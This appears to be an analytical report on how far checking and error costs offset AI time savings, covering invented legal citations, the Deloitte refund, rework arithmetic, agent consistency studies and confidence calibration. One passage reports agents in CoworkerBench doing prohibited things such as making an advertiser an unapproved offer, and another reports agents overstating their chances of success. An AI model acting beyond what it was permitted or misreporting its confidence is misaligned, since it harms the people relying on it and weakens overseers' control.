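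The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows lawyers to check a tool's output less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. *From Process to Evidence* points out that most lawyers can't run such tests and don't know where a particular tool tends to fail, so they have to verify everything or take a serious risk. This supports Yuvaraj's conclusion for now, but it also means the paradox depends on missing evidence that someone could collect.

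### What an invented citation costs

Invented citations are the best-known errors to escape checking in legal work. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

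These figures are often wrongly described as counts of punished lawyers. Of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 and a payment in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, or with a problem that no one noticed, so the database can't provide an error rate.

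Failing to check AI output can create work for other people as well as lead to a penalty. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes one example. In April 2025, the city of Cleveland asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit, and the opposing lawyer filed a brief that cited four cases that didn't exist. The city's lawyers looked for the cases and reported that they couldn't find them. The court searched too, then asked the lawyer for copies and received 1,395 pages of other case law. She admitted using AI at a hearing, and the court fined her $7,500. In November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely, though partly for neglecting clients in matters unrelated to AI.

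Courts sometimes make lawyers who file false citations pay for the work of finding them. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) describes as the country's highest such award. But *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) cites a California appeal in which the court refused to compensate the other side because its lawyers hadn't reported the invented cases. That gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations as well as their own.

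The checking rule suggests that lawyers should look up every citation. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so the median payment of $3,000 equals ten hours of work. If looking up a case takes two minutes and catches every invented one, it is worth doing when more than one citation in 300 is invented. If courts noticed only one invented citation in ten, a lawyer who cared only about the payment would check only when more than about one in 30 was invented. But her duty not to mislead the court applies even if no one is likely to notice.

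*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that sanctions have worked, because lawyers now check AI-written briefs to avoid a penalty that outweighs the effort of checking. Sanctions may have persuaded many lawyers to check, but the growing number of cases shows that others still don't. *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Legg, McNamara and Alimardani, 2025) gives automation bias as one explanation.

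Looking up a case shows only that it exists. In the Cleveland case, the court found that the lawyer had also misrepresented the significance of seven real decisions. *Is this Citation on Point?* warns that checking for existence alone may miss such errors, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that they were the hardest for automated checkers to detect. The 2026 paper also compared eight generations of ChatGPT and found no consistent fall in the rate of false legal citations, so a lawyer can't assume that a newer model has solved the problem.

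### The practitioners' objections

In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply to Yuvaraj in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, a practising lawyer objects that he has no new data and no time-and-motion study to support the claim that checking cancels the savings. The lawyer adds that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is quicker than starting from nothing. Yuvaraj also gives only one paragraph of his 28-page paper to lawyers who never go to court, and a firm can use AI for some parts of a file and not for others. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes verification costs as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

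The objection about data is fair, though the reply offers little data of its own. Its comparison with junior colleagues is less convincing. A supervisor learns which mistakes a junior lawyer tends to make, and juniors rarely invent cases. The reply also blames lawyers for using general chatbots instead of legal research tools. Magesh and colleagues found frequent errors in those tools too, and Vaquill cites a 2026 federal appeal in which a lawyer used one from Westlaw, a leading legal publisher.

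Another lawyer answered the critique in the comments. He argued that AI creates a burden that ordinary research doesn't, because a lawyer may spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, though a good database should usually make this search short. His stronger point is that checking the citations can't reveal what the AI left out. He thinks the paradox holds in many situations but not all.

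Controlled trials have found larger benefits than Yuvaraj's argument would suggest. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students to work with the legal research tool Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. The tools increased productivity on five of six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. If the gains had come entirely from working faster, students would have spent 33% to 57% less time per task, but the quality of their work also improved, so the time savings were probably smaller. Vincent AI didn't increase the number of invented facts or sources.

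Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes another trial, with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to combine source materials did so faster and 50% to 70% better. Everyone then used AI to revise a memo. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, so the students who wrote them must have accepted changes they should have rejected.

### How much of the argument survives

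Yuvaraj is right that lawyers have to check everything they file, because the tools produce false statements far more often than any reasonable threshold would allow, and lawyers can be suspended for filing them. His further claim, that checking uses up most of the time saved, is much weaker.

Higher stakes make a full check more important, but they don't make it proportionately longer. Reading 25 cases takes about as long for a $10,000 dispute as for a $10 million one. A lawyer might ask a colleague to reread the cases when more money is involved, but she would take the same extra care over research done by hand. A brief also doesn't take longer to check just because the tool wrote it faster.

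In an example from LLRX, an AI tool replaces ten hours of legal research with a document containing 25 citations. Confirming that each case exists and supports the point could, according to LLRX, take as long as the research. That would require 24 minutes per citation. At ten minutes each, checking would take a little over four hours, and the lawyer would save almost six. Some of that checking isn't extra work, because the ten hours would have included reading the cases she relied on. If she also has to repeat the search to find out what the tool missed, most of the saving disappears.

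Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly by making answers easier to verify. If so, it matters less that the models are opaque. The students in the Los Angeles experiment could compare each answer with a quote from the file, and they were more accurate, and faster even with checking time included. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints reduced the time taken by 30% without a measured loss of quality. AI summaries, which don't show the reader where to look, improved neither speed nor quality.

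These tasks had short answers in a known set of documents. Yuvaraj's argument is more plausible for open-ended research in an unfamiliar area of law, where the lawyer has to understand each case and look for others the tool missed. The trials can't show how much time would still be saved there after checking, because the participants were students who didn't have to sign a court filing and faced no sanction for a mistake. They may have checked much less than a practising lawyer would have to.

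## Why the average time saved can mislead

An AI tool can save at most 30 minutes on a task that takes 30 minutes by hand, even if it finishes instantly and the result needs no checking. The time lost to a mistake has no such limit, so a few failures can cancel the time saved on many tasks.

### A hundred letters

Suppose our official's department has to answer 100 letters from the public. Each reply takes 30 minutes by hand, so all 100 take 3,000 minutes. With an AI tool, each reply takes 10 minutes of prompting, checking and correcting. But some replies contain an escaped error, such as a wrong account of who can claim travel costs, and each of these replies takes 300 minutes to fix after someone complains. To keep the sums simple, assume that replies written by hand never need rework.

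| Replies that need rework | Writing and checking (minutes) | Rework (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 saved |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 | 500 saved |
| 7% | 1,000 | 2,100 | 3,100 | 100 lost |

Each reply saves 20 minutes at first, but each error loses 300 minutes, which is the time saved on 15 replies. The break-even error rate is therefore 20/300, or about 6.7%.

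The median is the time taken by the middle reply when all 100 are ordered from quickest to slowest. It is 10 minutes whether 5% or 7% of replies go wrong, so it can't show whether the tool saves time. The mean, which is the total time divided by 100, is 25 minutes at an error rate of 5% and 31 minutes at 7%. The tail is the few replies that go wrong. At 5%, these five replies take 310 minutes each and account for 1,550 of the 2,500 total minutes.

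The variance at 5% is 0.05 × 0.95 × 300², or 4,275 square minutes. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in minutes: about 65, more than twice the mean. A different tool might never cause a complaint but need an extra 15 minutes of repair on every reply. Its mean would also be 25 minutes, but its variance would be zero.

If the official writes only ten replies, the two tools would feel very different to her. With the steady tool, she always saves 50 minutes. With the erratic one, she has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten are fine, which saves her 200 minutes. If even one goes wrong, the ten replies take at least 400 minutes, compared with 300 by hand. Her expected saving is still 50 minutes, but she has a 40% chance of losing time.

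### Why the mean might be enough

A department that answers thousands of letters may not care about the official's bad week. If errors are independent and someone counts all the rework, good and bad luck largely cancel out, because the expected total saving grows in proportion to the number of letters, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

| Number of replies | Expected saving (minutes) | Chance of losing time overall |
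|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 500 | 23% |
| 500 | 2,500 | About 5% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | About 1% |

Over 10,000 replies, the department would almost certainly save between 37,000 and 63,000 minutes. If it refused the tool because some weeks go badly, it would give up about 830 hours of expected savings. Someone who is indifferent to risk values a guaranteed saving of 50 minutes the same as a gamble that saves 50 minutes on average, so they should choose between tools by their means alone. Even the official would probably save time overall if she wrote ten replies a week for a year.

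This argument is correct, and it shows that a wide spread isn't by itself a reason to reject a tool. But it assumes that the department knows the true mean, that errors are independent, that every lost minute matters equally, and that whoever chooses the tool cares about everybody's time. Many published averages overstate the true mean because they leave out rework, which would lower the mean for the letters from 25 minutes to 10.

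### Estimating the mean from a small trial

Suppose the department tries the tool on 20 letters first, and the true error rate is 5%.

| Errors in the trial | Chance | Average result per reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 20 minutes saved |
| One | 38% | 5 minutes saved |
| Two or more | 26% | At least 10 minutes lost |

Only the middle row gives the right answer. More than a third of the time, the department would find no errors in the trial and overstate the saving fourfold. A tool with a 7% error rate, which loses time, would still have a 23% chance of making no errors in the trial. After 20 replies with no errors, the department could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 14%, twice the break-even rate. Telling a 5% error rate from the break-even rate with any confidence would take about 660 replies, and the department would also have to wait for the complaints to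 arrive.

Errors that are rarer and take longer to resolve are even harder to detect. Suppose only one reply in 1,000 goes wrong, but it leads to a legal dispute that takes 250 hours to settle. The mean saving is again 25 minutes, because 250 hours spread over 1,000 replies is 15 minutes each. A trial of 100 replies would have a 90% chance of missing the problem.

AI developers have a similar difficulty when they test agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent attempts to fix software bugs, using three models, and found that a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. For the letters, a two-point difference in the error rate is enough to turn a saving into a loss.

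In Bartolucci and Vivo's model (*Queue & AI*, 2026), AI reduces the average time people spend on a task but makes very long tasks more common, which can also lengthen the wait for everyone else's work. They recommend that studies of AI at work report the full distribution of task times, including later rework, rather than only the mean. The distribution would show how much of the total time comes from a handful of cases. A short study would still miss any rework that began after it ended.

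### Errors that happen together

Errors may not be independent when one tool writes every reply. Suppose the tool has a 5% chance of getting a new rule on travel costs wrong, and if it does, all 100 replies repeat the mistake. The expected number of errors is still five and the expected saving is still 500 minutes, but the department now saves 2,000 minutes 95% of the time and loses 28,000 minutes (about 467 hours) the other 5%. The chance of a loss stays at 5% whether the tool writes 100 replies or 10,000. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, since one corrected paragraph might fix many of the replies.

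Using several models spreads the risk only partly, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 555 tasks in the kind of software companies use to manage customer records. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each failed 104 tasks. If their failures had been unrelated, all three would have failed the same task only about four times, but they did so 34 times. The two OpenAI models had 65 failures in common, and Claude Sonnet 5 shared 50 with each of them. Some tasks are probably hard for any model, which would explain much of the overlap, but it still means that a model used to check another's work may fail on the same tasks.

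### Deadlines, liability and other people's time

Losing 300 minutes in one afternoon can be much worse than losing 3 minutes on each of 100 days. Suppose the official has set aside 300 minutes for ten replies that must go out on Friday, and any errors are discovered the same day. By hand, she finishes exactly on time. With the tool, she has a 60% chance of finishing 200 minutes early and a 40% chance of finishing at least 100 minutes late. Weighted by probability, the early finishes gain her about 120 minutes and the late ones lose her about 70. If a minute of lateness hurts her more than about 1.7 times as much as finishing a minute early helps her, she should write the replies by hand, even though the tool saves time on average.

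Liability has a similar effect. Yuvaraj mentions a UK judge who said lawyers might be criminally liable for giving a court false AI-generated information. A lawyer can't make up for a prosecution with hours saved on other files. A large organisation can absorb some losses that would ruin an individual, for example by insuring against them or sharing the rework among its staff. The two may therefore reasonably reach different decisions about the same tool.

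The person who chooses the tool may also not be the one who deals with its errors. If 7% of the replies go wrong and a separate complaints team handles them, the official's team saves 2,000 minutes and the complaints team spends 2,100. A manager who timed only the official's team would find that AI had cut that team's work by two-thirds. The mean would still show the loss if the manager included both teams.

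A wide spread in time savings can even be an advantage. If the official could tell beforehand which five replies the tool would get wrong, she could write those by hand and use the tool for the other 95, which would take 1,100 minutes in total instead of 2,500. This wouldn't help with the steady tool, because every reply it drafts needs the same 15 minutes of repair.

### What Deloitte's errors cost

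Deloitte Australia's report for the Australian government is an unusually well-documented example of a small saving followed by a large loss. In December 2024, the employment department hired the firm to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's code, but the known errors came from two minor jobs at the end of the project. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the report's citations. For the citations, they gave the tool the full list of sources and a style guide, which sounds safe because the tool didn't have to find anything. The staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

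An academic noticed the problems and contacted a journalist, who sent questions to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August 2025. Emails released by the department show that the report cited two books and an article that apparently didn't exist, and gave a real article the wrong title. The report cited one of these books on five pages. According to Paoli (2025), it also included a fabricated quote attributed to a federal court judgment.

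Correcting a few footnotes would normally take an hour or two, but Deloitte investigated the errors, reviewed the whole report and found more. It also carried out what it called an independent review, directed by its chief risk officer, and delivered a corrected version five weeks after the journalist's questions. Senior staff at the firm and two government departments spent time on meetings and letters, some of which concerned a dispute over whether Deloitte had told the employment department that AI was responsible. The firm's findings and recommendations didn't change. In its apology that October, Deloitte (2025) admitted it hadn't followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

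The employment department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original A$440,000 contract. CFO Dive confirmed that Deloitte had paid it back.

None of the released letters gives the time that AI saved, but it can't have been more than the two jobs would have taken by hand. If the report had 150 citations and each took five minutes to complete and format, AI could have saved at most 12.5 hours on them. If a consultant's hour is worth A$300, the refund equals about 325 hours, which would cancel the largest possible saving on 26 such reports. These inputs are guesses, but the saving would be small next to the refund under any plausible assumptions.

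The refund moved money from Deloitte to the government, so it measures the firm's loss, not everyone's loss or the hours spent. No one has published a count of those hours, which would include the work of the academic, the journalist, the officials and the reviewers. Such a count would still leave out the damage to the firm's reputation.

The Deloitte refund, which Yuvaraj treats as a prototype for negligence claims over AI-generated advice, shows that such a loss can happen but not how likely one is. The errors became public because someone who knew the field read the footnotes and a newspaper took an interest. Nobody knows how many consultants used AI to format citations that year without a problem, or with a problem that no one has found. If 100 reports had used AI in this way, one refund would mean a failure rate of 1%; if 100,000 had, it would mean 0.001%. Famous cases also make the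 typical error look more harmful than it is, because a wrong footnote that someone corrects in five minutes never makes the news. Deloitte's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so the case is also weak evidence about the error rates of newer models.

### Whether an agent succeeds every time

In the letters example, every reply had the same 5% chance of an error. A tool that always got the same five replies wrong would have the same average error rate. The official could learn to write those five by hand, but if the errors were random, she would have to check all 100. Researchers have begun giving agents the same task many times to tell these two kinds of tool apart.

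Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests. One has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The other has 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. They give the example of an agent that approves a refund request three times out of five and refuses it twice, although the request and the policy are the same.

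Their measure of outcome consistency is (2s − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where s is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, an earlier formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The consistency figures in the first version of the paper are therefore too low.

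On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.5 was right 79.5% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its outcome consistency over five runs would have averaged about 0.48. Most of its failures must therefore have been on the same few tasks, although 26 tasks is a small sample. A broader consistency score, which also counts whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, was 0.84 for the customer-service tasks and 0.61 for the research tasks, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

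The team concludes that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability, and that larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones. They suggest this is because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. An agent can also score high on consistency by failing regularly. The least accurate of the 15 agents, right only 16.7% of the time, was more consistent than ten of the others for this reason.

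Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing how many tasks an agent completes at least once with how many it completes every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks 20 times each. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tested agents on everyday office work with simulated colleagues, and ran 94 of the tasks three times with its best agent. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Li (2026) studied an assistant that a company already uses to answer questions about its products. Li asked it 739 questions ten times each and recorded whether it found the right page.

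| Study | Agent | Runs per task | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Kimi K3 | 20 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| *CoworkerBench* | Astra 6.2 max | 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Li | Product-documentation assistant | 10 | 69.4% | 50.9% |

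The studies aren't directly comparable, because an agent has more chances to fail in 20 runs than in three. Within the first study, though, the agent that completed the most tasks at least once was far from the most dependable. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58.3%, but second by the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs, at 46.9%.

These results also show that a user learns little from trying a tool once. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs but completed only 47.5% of the tasks every time. About 29% of its successful runs were therefore on tasks that it failed at least once. If an agent completes a task for the official once, she can't assume it will complete the same task next week.

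A total can stay the same while results on individual tasks change. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds, but in the second round it failed 15 tasks it had passed before and passed 15 it had failed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming tasks, found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score from run to run and the least steady results on individual tasks. A company that gives an agent thousands of tasks might care only about the overall score, but someone waiting for one particular task would care whether that task succeeds.

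Which agent is better may depend on whether the user can check the work. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. A user who can run and check several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer GPT-6 Astra. Checking several attempts takes time, so running them helps only if each check is quick.

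An agent's reported confidence may not help a user decide what to check. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five OpenAI coding agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. A user who trusted those confidence reports would check almost everything.

Most of these tests record whether the agent succeeded, not how long a failure would take to fix. CoworkerBench gives some indication of how serious failures can be. Its best agent had mixed results on 32 tasks, and on 16 of them a failing run did something the task prohibited, such as making an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. A user loses some time checking a bad draft, but an offer that has already gone out may do much more harm. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work,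 yet unacceptable when it acts alone.

They also consider the objection that capable models will become reliable anyway. An agent that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent, but they reply that current models are far from that. The arithmetic partly supports the objection. If an agent succeeds in 95% of runs on average, the share of tasks it should complete 20 times in a row is between 36% and 95%, depending on whether its failures are scattered across tasks or concentrated in a few. At 99% accuracy, the range narrows to between 82% and 99%, so consistency matters less as accuracy approaches 100%. Agents haven't reached that level on realistic work, and models aren't fully reliable even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a new Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.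 The best model scored 92.4%.

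## Uneven reliability and the choice of which tasks to hand over

If the official knew which five of her hundred letters the tool would get wrong, she could write those herself. Uneven reliability, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called jagged intelligence, makes those letters hard to identify. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, treats this as a problem of missing information. Users may know how good a tool is on average, but they need to know how good it is at the task in front of them. Gans uses a simple mathematical model to work out how much worse off users are without that information.

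### Tasks on a line

Gans places every task on a line, with similar tasks close together. The tool has the right answers at scattered points on the line and estimates the others from the known answers on either side. Suppose it has a hospital's average waiting times for January, March and November. It can estimate February's fairly safely, because waiting times don't usually change much in a month, but its estimate for July could be a long way off.

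In the model, right answers drift unpredictably along the line, so distant tasks can have very different answers. If the nearest known points are at distances a and b on either side of a task, the expected squared error is

ab/(a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them. It is 0.5 for February, which is one month from the known point on each side, and 2 for July, which is four months from the known point on each side. The average error over a whole gap is a sixth of the gap's length, so a gap four times as long has four times the average error.

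### The inspection paradox

Gans compares the line to a bridge, with supports at the known points and planks that sag between them. The spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres.

This is an example of the inspection paradox. A randomly chosen place is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the gap a user experiences is on average twice the average gap. For other arrangements, the multiplier is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. On the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 metres and the mean is 5, which gives a multiplier of 1.36. With evenly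 spaced points, the multiplier is 1, so the two averages are equal.

The paradox undermines benchmarks that give each subject or type of task equal weight, however often people need it. BIG-bench, for example, averages an AI model's scores across 204 tasks, which is like averaging the spans to get 5 metres. The average from a benchmark that samples tasks in proportion to how often they come up is sound, and is like the 6.8-metre figure. Gans considers Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions, closer to this kind. The mean time per letter in the official's department is also sound, because it is calculated from the letters the department receives.

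Equal weighting can also give developers poor incentives. Suppose a developer can add one support to the bridge. Putting it in the middle of the long span reduces the experienced average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while putting it in the middle of the short span reduces it only to 6.6. The plain average falls to 3.3 metres either way, so an equally weighted benchmark would give both improvements the same score.

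### What it is worth to know where a tool fails

Gans assumes that a user loses value in proportion to the tool's squared error, and that she will accept an average span of at most 6 metres. To put this in minutes, suppose a perfect answer saves her an hour. She then saves nothing on a task with a squared error of 1 and loses time on one with a larger error. The table gives the average result per task, counting tasks she does by hand as zero. The last column shows the result if the developer doubles the number of supports, which cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres.

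| When she uses the tool | Spans of 2 and 8 metres | Spans of 1 and 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| On every task | 8 minutes lost | 26 minutes saved |
| On short spans only | 8 minutes saved | 10 minutes saved |
| Wherever it saves time | 15 minutes saved | 26 minutes saved |

A user who can't see where the tool fails has to use it for everything or nothing. She is right to refuse it on the original bridge. A manager who went by the plain average of 5 metres would adopt the tool, expecting to save 10 minutes per task, but the staff would lose 8 minutes on each. Gans suggests this is why organisations adopt tools with strong benchmark scores and then find that their workers distrust them.

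A user who can tell where the tool fails gains from the same tool. She uses it on all the short spans and within about 1.2 metres of each support on the long ones, and these cases make up 43% of her tasks. In the version of the model with randomly scattered known points, she would save about 20 minutes per task, while a user who cannot tell where the same tool fails would only break even.

Finding out whether the tool is reliable on a particular task also takes time. Gans concludes that this check is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves compared with using the tool blindly, which on the original bridge is about 23 minutes per task. But a sensible user who didn't know whether the tool was reliable would work by hand, so for her the check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 15 minutes.

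Doubling the supports halves every gap but leaves the relative unevenness unchanged. The walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and the average gap she experiences, now 3.4 metres, is still 36% above the plain average. Gans offers this as a reason why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve. Those failures can waste less time than before, however. On the denser bridge, every task at least breaks even, so knowing where the tool is weak no longer saves any time. If the points are scattered randomly, some long gaps always remain, but finding them still becomes less useful as the tool improves.

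### Learning by experience

Most users have to learn where a tool works by trying it and checking the results. Gans models a careful user who always tests the kind of task she is least sure about and assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. How fast she learns depends mainly on how many ways tasks can differ. Under one standard model of rough, uneven reliability, if tasks differ in only one respect, she must check about four times as many tasks (80 instead of 20, for example) before his formula guarantees that her uncertainty has halved. If they differ in five respects, such as subject, length, format, sources and reader, she must check about 64 times as many, or 1,280 instead of 20.

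This fits the common experience that people soon learn what a tool can do with a standard form but remain unsure about open-ended requests. Real users probably learn more slowly than the formula implies, because few can justify testing a tool on tasks they expect it to fail.

Avoiding those tasks creates what Gans calls an abstention trap. If the official stopped using AI for spreadsheets after a bad experience in 2023, she wouldn't notice when later tools became good at them, and the improvement would save her no time until she tried again. She might notice sooner if the tools also got better at similar tasks that she still gave them. Gans assumes that an update never makes a tool worse at anything. If updates can make it worse, the official also has to recheck the tasks she already trusts it with.

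### How much depends on the assumptions

Gans's argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the gaps in a real tool's knowledge. The single line is a simplification because real tasks differ in many ways at once. Gans shows that the paradox still holds with more dimensions, where users are more likely to land in large empty regions than small ones, but the multiplier for the error may change.

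The doubling also depends on how the known points are scattered. If a few gaps were enormous, the multiplier could be much larger than two. The model also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If most tasks fell in short gaps instead, the multiplier could be less than one. Developers have good reason to train their tools on common requests, which would shorten the gaps where most tasks fall. If 80% of the official's tasks fell on short spans, the average error she experienced would be 3.2 metres, and the plain average of 5 would understate how well the tool worked for her.

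The model's assumption that error grows with distance from a known point is harder to defend. It fits an estimated waiting time, which can be wrong by a little or a lot, better than a citation, which either exists or doesn't. The model also assumes that the tool is perfectly reliable at a known point, but in repeated tests the agents often failed tasks they had completed before.

The gain from choosing task by task does not depend on any of these assumptions. It exists whenever a tool saves time on some tasks and loses time on others, and the user can tell them apart quickly enough. Only experiments can show whether people can do that.

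### The consultants' experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

About half the consultants were given 18 tasks for developing an idea for a new shoe, such as dividing the market into groups and writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was good at these tasks. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and received higher marks for quality.

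The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in notes from interviews with company insiders, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. The researchers had revised the case several times so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The 47-minute threshold for the cost of a wrong answer comes from this case, in which accuracy fell from 84.5% without AI to 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction. Consultants with GPT-4 alone took 18% less time than those without AI, and 70.6% of them chose the right brand, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

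The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's answer, and the case resembled their daily work, yet many didn't notice that the tool was wrong. Their managers might not have noticed either. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity and persuasiveness, and the AI groups averaged 6.9 and 7.3 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for those without AI. The AI groups scored higher even among recommendations that named the wrong brand.

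The researchers chose a single task that the tool handles badly, so the experiment shows what can happen when people meet such a task, but not how often they meet one. The researchers also did not ask anyone to sort a mixed set of tasks into those for the tool and those for themselves. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026) notes that the study appeared in a journal only in March 2026, but the consultants used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a new model can do well on a task that earlier models did badly.

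### Can people predict where AI will help?

METR's second trial provides more recent evidence. Programmers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before they knew whether they could use it. In a reanalysis of the data, AI sped up work by 6% overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest.

This suggests the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, but the evidence is weak. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margin of error. The programmers had also held back some of the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, so the data may leave out their best predictions. Even so, they seem to have been much better at ranking tasks than at estimating the savings. A 12% speedup saves an hour only on a task that takes more than eight hours by hand.

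In an experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people were much more likely to hand a decision to an AI system if they believed it would be right. To delegate well, people also need to know how well they would do themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Fügener and colleagues in which people delegated poorly because they misjudged their own knowledge, while an AI system delegated efficiently to people.

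### Asking the tool how confident it is

A tool that reported its confidence accurately could spare users much of this learning. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. But calibration isn't enough to show which answers need checking. If a tool gets 80 of 100 letters right and reports 80% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the official doesn't know which 20 are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

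*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and most were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, their average estimate was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. A user who relied on the models' stated confidence would check too little on the tasks where they fail most.

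Coding agents can overestimate or underestimate their chances of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three agents that succeeded on 22% to 35% of their tasks, and all three overestimated their chances. The five OpenAI agents nearly always succeeded but reported low confidence. Michael and colleagues found this pattern too, although the two studies used different agents and tasks.

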